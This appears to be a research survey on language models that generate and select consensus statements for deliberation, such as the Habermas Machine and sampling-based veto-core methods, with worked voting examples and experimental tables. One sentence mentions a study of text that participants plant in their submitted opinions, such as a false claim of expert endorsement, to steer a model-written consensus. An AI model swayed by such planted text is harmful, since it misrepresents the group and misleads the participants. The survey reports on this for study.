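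They then show that, under a linear model of preferences, the chatbot can choose the people first and simulate only those, and that the simulated pool needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population. But the complaints they consider involve only responses that individual people would give. Fish and colleagues' guarantee also covers compromises that no individual would have proposed, and Kraiczy and colleagues give this up for speed. In experiments on political questions and personal advice, their method met the condition more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did. The experiments measured how well the selected responses represented the other simulations, but not how well the simulations represent people.

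The same question arises when simulated politicians judge a slate. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers assess how well model-written "bridging statements" about legislative projects reflect their positions, with the parties' press releases as a comparison. Each simulated lawmaker answers in words. The method measures how close the answer is in meaning to each of the five points on a rating scale, converts those similarities into probabilities, and uses the probability-weighted average as the rating. These ratings allow fine distinctions between statements, but they are useful only if the real lawmakers would roughly agree with them.

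For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements. Organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of BJR. Otherwise, they could choose a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people had voted on. The result would then be at least as representative, by this standard, as one from an ordinary consultation, even if every answer from the language model had been wrong. The vote cannot rule out violations involving statements that no participant wrote, so for those the guarantee still depends on the generative query. Chooi and colleagues draw random statements from a generator, so they do not have to find a best one.

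## Consensus statements chosen from a generated shortlist

A slate can include a separate statement for each camp, but a contract or a peace agreement needs one text that everybody will accept. To produce such a text, several systems collect participants' opinions in their own words, have a language model draft many versions of a group statement from them, and then pick one by a vote or a formula.

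### Predicting who will agree

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. British participants in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. A version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then took one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree.

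A social welfare function combined the predictions u₁, …, uₙ for each candidate into a single number:

$$W_\alpha = \Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \qquad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1).$$

With α = 0, this is the average. As α grows, the lowest predictions count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. Suppose the reward model predicts that four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all rate a second statement 5. The first has the higher average, 5.75 against 5. But with α = 2 the first scores 4.3 and the second still scores 5, so the second wins.

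The researchers trained the generator on statements that participants had rated as high quality, whether or not they agreed with them, so that the candidates would keep taking different positions. They trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups.

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model prompted without further training more than 70 percent of the time. Ranking 16 candidates also did better than using a single sample from the trained generator, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Participants preferred their favorite candidate to their favorite opinion by another member 65 percent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because members had written their opinions to state their own views, not to find a compromise.

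The statements reflected the particular group's opinions. The researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

Changing the welfare function did not reliably affect the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximizing the average had already served the dissenters well. The shortlist may also have had too little variety, because a formula that favors the least satisfied person makes no difference if the same candidate is best for everybody.

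### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
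2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each participant would rank the 16.
4. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several finalists, four according to Chooi and colleagues.
5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze rule picks a winner.
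6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the developers explain why they switched from a welfare function to rankings. Averaging ratings assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

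The Schulze rule is easiest to follow when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

| | 4 people | 2 people | 3 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The rule compares chains of such victories, and a chain is as strong as the number of votes behind its weakest link. The strongest chain from A to C goes through B and has strength 6. The strongest chain back is C's direct victory over A, with strength 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 7 to 5, and therefore wins. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins, because no chain of victories leads to it. (In a group of five, at least two of the majorities in a three-way cycle are equal, so the Schulze rule ends in a tie that something else has to break.)

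### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants, including those who supplied training data. The main results were these:

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | 56% preferred the machine's |
| Revised statement against the original winner | 1,692 in 349 groups | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
| Change in group agreement after using the machine | The same 349 groups | Up by about 8 percentage points |
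| Change after only reading and rating one another's opinions | 372 in 75 groups | No significant change |

The human mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, and they wrote their statements without a critique round. The machine beat them 56 to 44, which is respectable but does not show that it would beat a professional. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority view. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where people took minutes.

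Group agreement is the difference between the shares of a group on the two sides of a question. If one member of a group of five crosses from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the three cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. The last row of the table shows that exposure to other people's views was not enough to produce this convergence. But the AI may not have been essential. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

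To measure how much each side influenced the statements, the researchers placed the embedding of every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first winning statements. This weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Yet people's own positions shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Chooi and colleagues add that a slight majority can still override a particular minority even when the average is good.

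The developers repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the United Kingdom. The assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony usual at such events. Agreement within groups rose again. There was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

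### Sound elections with missing candidates

The Schulze rule, like any voting rule, can satisfy all its axioms even if the generator never writes a compromise that all five members would have ranked first. A kind of statement that makes up 1 percent of the generator's output has about a 15 percent chance of appearing among 16 candidates, and a 47 percent chance of appearing among the 64 from which four finalists are chosen. The number of samples needed depends on the guarantee one wants.

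Holding the election in two stages also means that the same rankings can elect different statements, depending on how the samples fall into batches. Suppose the nine people's three statements are among the 64 candidates, and each beats the other 61. If the three fall into different batches, all of them reach the final and A wins. If A and C share a batch, C eliminates A and then loses the final to B. If A and B share one, A eliminates B and then loses the final to C. A Condorcet winner among all 64 would win its batch and then the final however the samples were batched, provided that the reward model predicts everyone's ranking correctly.

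The proviso matters because, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the model infers preferences that other methods elicit directly. Participants can correct a wrong prediction about a finalist when they vote, but they never see the other 60 candidates. The developers propose letting people see and correct the predictions made on their behalf. They also worry that the model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words.

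The developers acknowledge that the generator had no special mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of candidates, apart from preventing exact repeats. Yet when they removed parts of the system to test their effects, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. An election can only help if the candidates differ, so generating a more varied set would probably be worthwhile.

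### Building fairness into the writing

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Carter Blair and Kate Larson, starts from the objection that a vote over finished statements leaves their production opaque and gives the language model control of the agenda. Blair and Larson instead treat writing as a series of small decisions. At each step the state is the text so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. (The "MDP" of the title is a Markov decision process, the standard model of such step-by-step choices.)

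A base model proposes a few likely tokens at each step, and the possible continuations form a tree of statements. Each participant i has a policy πᵢ, a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The participant's utility for a statement X is Pᵢ(X), the probability that πᵢ gives to the whole text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens.

They first look for a fair lottery over statements. If p is a lottery, person i's expected utility is Uᵢ(p) = Σ p(X) Pᵢ(X). The lottery is in the ex-ante core if no group S of the n participants has an alternative lottery p′ with

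$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p') \;\ge\; U_i(p) \quad\text{for every } i \in S,$$

and a strict inequality for at least one member. A third of the participants, in other words, control a third of the probability, and they have a complaint if they could do better with that third alone. "Ex ante" means that the lottery is fair before anybody draws from it.

A lottery that maximizes Nash welfare, the sum of log Uᵢ(p), is always in the core. To generate text from this lottery, the system samples each token according to its probability under the lottery, given the tokens already written.

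Suppose two people want statement X and a third wants Y. Each person assigns a utility of 1 to the statement they want and 0 to the other. Only the ratios between one person's utilities matter. The Nash lottery picks X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3. Always picking X would not be in the core, because the third person could get a utility of 1/3 alone. If we add a compromise Z that gives everyone a utility of 0.8, the Nash lottery picks Z every time, and all three people are better off.

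This works only if Z is in the tree, and the full tree for a statement of ordinary length is too large to search. Blair and Larson therefore propose choosing among whole blocks of tokens, which leaves out most statements. The lottery is still in the core relative to the statements that remain, which they compare to judging an election by the candidates who ran. But they prove that the loss of Nash welfare has no limit, because the pruning may remove the statements everybody values, such as Z. Like the Schulze rule's axioms, the core guarantee doesn't cover statements left off the list. Their numerical test of the core used a tree with only 81 statements.

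A group that needs one text may also object to a lottery that sometimes produces Y. An alternative is to choose the statement that maximizes egalitarian welfare, which is the log-probability that the least satisfied person's policy assigns to the text. Choosing the best token one step at a time tends to produce hedging, because no opening that takes a position pleases everyone. The search methods therefore look ahead. One examines four tokens at a time, and another, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at every step.

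The tests of these methods used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, represented the participants. The score is the perplexity of the text for the least satisfied participant, averaged over the questions. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2.87 means the participant's policy gives a typical token a probability of about 1/2.87, or 35 percent.

| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied |
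|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The comparison provides little evidence about people, because beam search optimized the same score that the table reports, using the same model that computed it. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Llama may assign a low likelihood to another model's prose whatever view it expresses. In a separate check against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, Blair and Larson found that a similar likelihood score predicted the ratings only weakly, though better when the model was given more of each person's opinion. They also have no fairness guarantee for the single statement, which can never contain a token that the base model does not propose.

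### Agreement or acceptable wording

A statement could also have high probability under everyone's policy because it is generic. Real people might endorse a statement for the same reason. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example about whether to lower speed limits. Two participants thought the limits were mostly fine, while a third wanted them lowered to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The generated statement describes the current limits as appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. It includes some of the third participant's reasons for lowering the limits but rejects lowering them.

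For this reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair", which people can sign whether they want a minimum wage of £12 or £15.

Tessler and colleagues asked people whether they personally agreed with a statement, not just whether they could accept it. In about two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. However, in 60 percent of rounds they reported that their view had not changed. Some may have found a better expression of what they already thought, while others may have found wording vague enough to fit it, and the survey can't distinguish between these cases.

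The developers answer that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse it as a fair account of the group's views, including its remaining disagreements. Such an account can inform later proposals. This is a reasonable defense of the statement as a summary, but it also means that a high endorsement rate is not a mandate for any policy. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that someone could present a generated consensus as unanimous and use it to justify actions the group never approved. An organizer could test whether a statement settles anything by asking its supporters to choose between two specific policies that both fit it. If they split as they did before, the statement is only worded so that both sides can accept it.

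Statements could become blander as groups grow. The experiments used groups of at most five, and the developers concede that maximizing endorsement among thousands might produce short statements with little substance. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement at each table, and merging the statements ten at a time. People could then inspect the statements at every level. But if each merger simply followed the majority, a view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six ten-table clusters could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000.

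Other critics doubt that agreement should be the target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never held that deliberation should be steered toward consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to optimize already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. It concludes that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. Participants can do some contesting in the critique round, but no one can trace how an opinion led to a sentence. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results and argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The developers agree that their procedure gives up chances to build trust and empathy in return for privacy and less social pressure.

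### Newer evidence and uses

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation that an AI would facilitate, though they did not see what such a system produces. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to allocate money to charity were equally satisfied (an average rating of 4.5) and felt about equally heard whether or not a language model facilitated the discussion. The model joined a live conversation instead of writing a statement, so the study tests the general appeal of AI help more than that of the Habermas Machine.

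In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave language-model agents the initial answers of people in 100 real groups and had the agents discuss the same logic puzzle. In comparisons that accounted for how actively people had participated, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Consensus in the simulated groups did not track whether the group was right. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings and does not simulate discussions, but the result counts against replacing its human votes with simulated ones.

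*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that left the final decision entirely to people. AI and experts helped prepare the collective statements. All participants then rated their agreement with every statement and ranked the whole set, and the organizers counted the votes without AI inference. According to the paper, this was because errors or bias in the earlier steps could discredit the claim to common ground.

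*Habermolt* (2026) instead delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, on the grounds that people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gives the AI a smaller role. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, a chatbot helped people think through their own views before they met, but wrote nothing for the group. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those of groups that had not reflected beforehand. Revel's approach avoids the problem of the generated shortlist because people still have to find their own compromises.

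When a model writes the shortlist, participants may try to influence it through the opinions they submit. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies such planted text, including a claim that Oxford and MIT professors have endorsed a policy and that the consensus should therefore reflect it.

### What could carry over to training a general model

None of these systems trains the values of a general-purpose model. Bakker and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write statements for whichever group supplied the opinions, so a group with opposite views would get an opposite statement from the same model. Each statement addresses one question, and the people it represents can reject it. A general assistant answers millions of people who never wrote an opinion on the question and can't vote on its drafts.

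The personal reward model could carry over most directly to AI training. It makes separate predictions for each person, which keeps disagreement visible, unlike the single score of ordinary RLHF. Developers can then choose an aggregation rule openly and change it without retraining the predictor. Conitzer and colleagues' proposed vote among simulated evaluators would work this way, and it would need good data on many kinds of people. Tessler and colleagues found that their small reward model, trained on participants' own rankings, did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

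The final human vote is harder to transfer because developers couldn't hold one for every answer an assistant gives. They could hold one for a sample of contested prompts, asking evaluators to rank the finalists and also write what they would have preferred. If evaluators kept describing the same missing answer, the developers would know that the problem was in the generator rather than the voting rule.

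## Guarantees against statements that were never generated

Asking evaluators what they would have preferred can expose a gap in the shortlist, but only after the vote and only if someone thinks of the missing answer. Chooi and colleagues look for a guarantee that covers every statement the generator could have written, including those it never wrote. They build it from a roughly forty-year-old idea that gives groups of voters the power to block options they dislike.

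### Striking options off a finite list

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure called voting by veto. Each voter suggests one option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. Because there is one more option than voters, exactly one survives, and it is nobody's least favorite. Three years later Hervé Moulin extended the idea to coalitions, so that a group with a given share of the voters can veto the same share of the options.

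With n voters and m options, a coalition T blocks an option c if there is a set S of options such that every member of T prefers everything in S to c, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

A coalition of 30 percent of the voters can block an option if they all prefer the same set of more than 70 percent of the options to it. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

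Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with four voters and five options.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | e | b | d | a |
| | b | e | b | c |
| | c | c | e | d |
| | d | d | c | e |
| Worst | a | a | a | b |

To block an option, a single voter must prefer more than 3.75 of the five options to it, which means four, so one voter can block only their last choice. Voter 1 blocks a, and voter 4 blocks b. Two voters must both prefer at least three options to the one they block. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer b, c and e to d, so they block d. Three voters must all prefer at least two options to the one they block. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer b and e to c, so they block c. No coalition can block e, so e is the only option in the core. Mueller's procedure also leaves e, since voter 1 strikes a, voter 2 strikes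 d, voter 3 strikes c and voter 4 strikes b.

Coalitions could not have much more power than this. If any half of the voters could veto more than half of the options, two halves with opposite rankings could together veto every option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) credits Moulin with the general result that proportional veto power is the most a rule can give coalitions without sometimes leaving no option to choose.

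Moulin also proved that on a finite list the core always contains at least one option, but it can contain many. If a fifth voter with the ranking c, a, d, b, e joins the example, every option except a is in the core. When many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. The core therefore narrows the list, and another rule has to pick the winner from it. Ianovski and Kondratev propose veto by consumption, in which all voters eat away at their least favorite remaining option at the same speed and move on to the next worst when it is gone. The option that lasts longest wins, and it is always in the core.

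### Measuring options by how often they come up

Nobody can count a share of the options when there are infinitely many. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. If μ(S) is the probability that one sample from the distribution D falls in the set S, then a coalition T ε-blocks a statement when all its members prefer everything in S to that statement, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

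The ε-core consists of the statements that no coalition ε-blocks. The slack ε makes blocking harder. At ε = 0.1, the 30 percent need to agree on more than 80 percent of the generator's output, rather than more than 70 percent.

The weights can change the result. Ianovski and Kondratev open with the population used throughout the earlier sections, in which 60 percent of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. They see a good case for a if the three are candidates for president, since a majority of the public would oppose b. But if the three are settlements of an armed dispute, a is unlikely to stop the violence. With equal weights and no slack, the core contains only b, the minority's first choice. The 40 percent prefer b and c to a, and those two make up 67 percent of the output, more than the 60 percent needed to rule out a. Everybody prefers b to c, which rules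 out c.

In general, the 40 percent can block a when a makes up less than 40 percent of the output, and the 60 percent can block b when a makes up more than 40 percent. With the earlier weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the core contains a instead of b. Which of the two can be blocked depends only on how often a comes up, whereas their order under the Borda count depended only on how often c did.

The smallest ε that puts a statement in the ε-core is its critical ε, which Chooi and colleagues use to measure how well the statement represents common ground. It equals the largest value of μ(S) + |T|/n − 1 that any coalition can reach, or zero if no coalition gets above zero. For example, the insult that 49 percent of people rank below the other 99 percent of the output has a critical ε of 0.48. Lower is better. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards.)

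### Why the exact core can be empty

Suppose the generator can write infinitely many statements, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It writes statement i with probability 1/2ⁱ, and everybody prefers higher numbers, perhaps because each statement adds one more useful detail. Whatever statement a group picks, the whole population prefers the next one. When ε = 0, a coalition of everybody can block the chosen statement if the one they prefer has a positive probability, which the next one always does. Every statement is therefore blocked, and the core is empty.

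A slack of 0.1 fixes this. The statements after number 3 have a total probability of 0.125, so everybody together can still block number 3. The statements after number 4 have a total probability of 0.0625, which is too little to block it, so number 4 and everything after it are in the ε-core.

Real models write texts of limited length, so their universe of statements is finite, and a finite universe always has a nonempty core, even with unequal weights. But if the list above stopped at statement 100, the core would contain only that statement, which the generator would write about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The slack is still needed because sampling would in practice never find such a statement.

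### Sample first, then strike

The algorithm of Chooi and colleagues has three steps:

1. Draw τ statements from the generator.
2. Pick a person at random from the population, ask which of the remaining statements they like least, and remove it.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

The paper sets the number of statements at

$$\tau = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\,\ln\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right),$$

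where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This formula contains neither the size of the population nor anything about D.

The procedure applies Mueller's method to τ − 1 randomly drawn voters (the same person may be drawn twice). The surviving statement is therefore in the exact core for the sampled people and statements. The remaining step is to prove that it is also in the ε-core for the whole population and every statement the generator could produce.

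The sample has to be accurate about at most τ coalitions and τ sets of statements, one of each for every sampled statement. It doesn't have to represent every possible coalition accurately, which no sample could do, since a population of 100 already contains about 10³⁰ of them. For each sampled statement outside the ε-core, choose one coalition T and one set of statements S that ε-block it. Their two shares add up to more than 1 + ε. If the sample underestimates each share by at most ε/4, the shares in the sample still add up to more than 1, so the sampled members of T block the statement within the sample, and it cannot survive.

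How accurately a random sample measures a share depends on the sample's size, which is why pollsters interview about as many people for a national poll as for a city one.

### Thirty samples or ten thousand

With ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 percent, about 30 samples are enough if the only aim is for the sample to contain an acceptable statement, meaning one in the ε-core. This is because the ε-core always makes up at least a share ε of the generator's output. Suppose each person in turn strikes out the (1 − ε)/n of the output that they like least among what remains, which leaves a share ε at the end. Now suppose a coalition T could ε-block some remaining statement, using a set S. Because that statement was never struck out, the members of T struck out only statements they liked no better, all of which lie outside S. Together they struck out (1 − ε)|T|/n, which is at least |T|/n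 − ε and therefore, by the definition of ε-blocking, more than everything outside S. That is impossible, so everything left is acceptable. A single sample is then acceptable with probability at least 0.1, and the chance that 30 samples all miss is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent.

By the same reasoning, a batch of 16 statements, as in the Habermas Machine, is guaranteed a 95 percent chance of containing an acceptable one only if the slack is at least about 0.17. The Habermas Machine draws its four finalists from 64 statements in total, which lowers the required slack to about 0.05.

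The first 30 samples probably include an acceptable statement, but identifying one takes far more samples, about 10,800 by the formula for τ. This is because one has to estimate what share of people object to each statement and what share of the output they prefer to it.

Chooi and colleagues prove with a small example that part of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose the generator produces only two statements, each the favorite of half the population, and one of them makes up 61 percent of the output. At ε = 0.1, the people who prefer the common statement can block the rare one, because 0.61 is more than 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, but the other half cannot block the common one. Any algorithm therefore has to determine which statement is more common, which is like finding out which way a coin is biased. About 55 samples give the right answer 95 percent of the time. If ε is 0.01 and the split is 51.1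 to 48.9, this rises to about 5,600, while the number of samples needed to contain an acceptable statement rises only from 30 to 300. A similar example, in which the two statements are equally common but slightly more people prefer one, shows that the number of strikes must grow in the same way.

Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the upper and lower bounds both grow with 1/ε², so no algorithm can avoid that growth. But the lower bound is 55 samples and the upper bound is 10,800. Much of the gap comes from loose estimates in the proof, which limits the error in each of the two shares separately. Only their sum matters, and it can be off by nearly ε before anything goes wrong. Bounding the sum directly gives approximately the condition τe^{−τε²} ≤ δ, which a little over 1,000 samples satisfy.

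Even 1,000 statements would be a lot for people, because the first person drawn has to find their least favorite among all of them. Chooi and colleagues show that this person can do it through pairwise comparisons, first comparing two statements, then comparing the worse one with a third, and so on. The whole procedure takes about half a million comparisons with 1,000 statements and about 58 million with 10,800, so the voters would have to be simulated at this scale. The number of comparisons is about half the number of voters times the number of statements. Chooi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can find a member of the sample's exact core with fewer than about that many.

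### What a coalition still cannot block

The slack ε limits the protection of small groups. A coalition with a share t of the population can rule out at most a share t − ε of the output, starting with what it likes least. At ε = 0.1, 30 percent of people can rule out their worst 20 percent, and 10 percent of people can rule out nothing. Protecting groups of 2 or 3 percent would require an ε of about 0.01, which takes roughly 1.5 million samples under the paper's formula.

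The guarantee also does not cover a single excellent statement that the generator rarely writes. The whole group can block a statement only if all its members prefer more than ε of the generator's output to it. Suppose all five members of a group rank one compromise first, but the generator writes it once in 100 attempts. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm may return something that all five like less. The guarantee therefore covers statements that were never generated, but only in sets that together make up more than ε of the output. Fish and colleagues' guarantee has no such exception, but it depends on a language model finding the best statement in the whole universe of possible statements.

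Dong and colleagues object that the core can select an option that nobody approves, even if almost everybody approves almost all the others. Suppose ten people consider eleven statements. Each person ranks a different statement last, and all of them rank the same statement, z, second to last. Everyone approves all but their bottom two. Each person can block their own last choice, so only z is left, although nine of the ten people approve each of the other statements. The slack helps here because those other statements have a critical ε of only 0.009. Dong and colleagues' preferred remedy makes a coalition's power to block an option depend on how many people approve that option. The rule then requires data on which options each person finds acceptable, as well as their rankings.

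Protecting minorities can also make the outcome much worse for everyone else. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) discusses a model in which people and options are points in a space, and an option is worse for a person the farther it is from them. With m equally weighted options, the total distance from people to an option in the core can be up to 2m − 1 times the lowest possible total, or 199 times for 100 options. The best voting rules keep the total within 3 times the lowest possible. Some of them choose from a veto core in which each option's weight is its share of first-place votes. The distribution D comes close to those weights if the generator writes what a randomly drawn person would most like to see.

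### Elections among personas

To approximate such a generator in their experiments, Chooi and colleagues used a published set of synthetic personas, each a detailed description of an imaginary American adult. For each run they drew 100 personas, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one statement on behalf of each and ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. D gave every statement the same probability. The voting rules received only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, but the researchers calculated the winner's critical ε from all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They tested six topics, the three most and three least polarizing from a longer list.

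With these numbers, critical ε moves in steps of 0.01, so a value below 0.01 means that no coalition can block the statement.

| Rule | Abortion: mean critical ε | Abortion: share of results below 0.01 | Other five topics: range of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0–0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0050–0.0233 |
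| Plurality | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0072–0.0108 |

Veto by consumption did almost perfectly with 20 samples, even though the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that number, so the worst case is evidently far from typical. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, presumably because a statement can win with a few first-place votes even when most other voters rank it near the bottom.

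The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, did well on average, but in its worst run on abortion the winner's critical ε was above 0.14. A value of 0.14 corresponds, for instance, to 40 percent of the voters all preferring the same 74 percent of the statements to the winner.

However, the test was easy. More than half of the abortion statements and more than 70 percent of those on the other topics were in the exact core, so even a weak rule could score well. This is probably because the prompt asked each persona for a "bridging statement" aimed at finding common ground. Sharper statements would probably have separated the rules more. The comparison also favors veto by consumption, which is designed to choose from the core that critical ε measures. Its low score confirms that sampling works, but doesn't show that people would consider its winners better common ground than the Borda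 count's.

When so many statements are in the core, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. This would combine protection for minorities with a rough measure of general satisfaction.

### Statements written directly by a model

They also had a language model write its own consensus statements, giving it different amounts of information, and placed each statement in every voter's ranking of the original 100. The table gives the mean critical ε on abortion for the mixed electorate, an all-conservative electorate and an all-progressive one.

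| What the model saw | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| The 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| The statements and the 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| (Veto by consumption) | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0 |

For the mixed electorate, even a model given no information about the voters did about as well as the Schulze rule. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the common ground a language model identifies agrees well with the veto core. They add that the written statements beat many standard rules, including Schulze, but their figures support this mainly for abortion. On four of the other five topics, the Schulze winner had a lower mean critical ε than all four kinds of written statement.

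For conservative voters, three of the four kinds did worse on abortion than a statement picked at random. The researchers had expected trouble with any electorate that leans strongly to one side, because developers train models to suit the general population, but progressive voters caused very little trouble. The model's default compromise on abortion seems to be acceptable to progressive personas but not to conservative ones. The problem was also much smaller on other topics. When the model had descriptions of the conservative voters, its mean critical ε stayed below 0.01 on all five.

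More information did not always improve the model's choices, and showing a model voters' rankings is evidently no substitute for applying a voting rule to them. When the model had to choose one of the 100 existing statements on abortion for the mixed electorate, it did very well from the text alone, with a mean of 0.0013. Adding 20 voters' rankings of all the statements to the prompt raised the mean to 0.0593, about the same as for a random choice.

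### What simulated voters can establish

All of these voters were prompts to GPT-5 mini, which had also written the original statements. Chooi and colleagues had trouble getting usable rankings from it. When they asked it to rank 100 statements at once, it often returned nearly the same ranking for very different personas, for example the order in which it had received the statements. When they asked for scores instead, the resulting rankings in one test were almost exactly the reverse of the order of presentation. They finally had the model pick each persona's top ten and bottom ten, then repeat this with the remaining statements. This produced 98 different rankings for 100 personas, with almost no trace of the presentation order.

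The simulated voters' rankings can differ from one another without being accurate. When the researchers allowed the model more reasoning, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the old ones, so a persona's opinions depend partly on how much the model reasons. Nobody compared the rankings with those of real people who fit the descriptions. If simulated voters agree with one another too readily, as Shao found in simulated discussions, every rule's critical ε will be too low. The contrast between conservative and progressive electorates is also hard to interpret, because a political slant in the model could affect the statements, the voters, or both.

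The researchers repeated the comparison of voting rules on real ballots, including Polish local elections, Eurovision and rankings from the Habermas Machine study. The rules came out in the same order, from veto by consumption to plurality. This supports the ranking of the rules but not the sampling, because the rules had access to every voter and every option. With full access, veto by consumption always scores zero.

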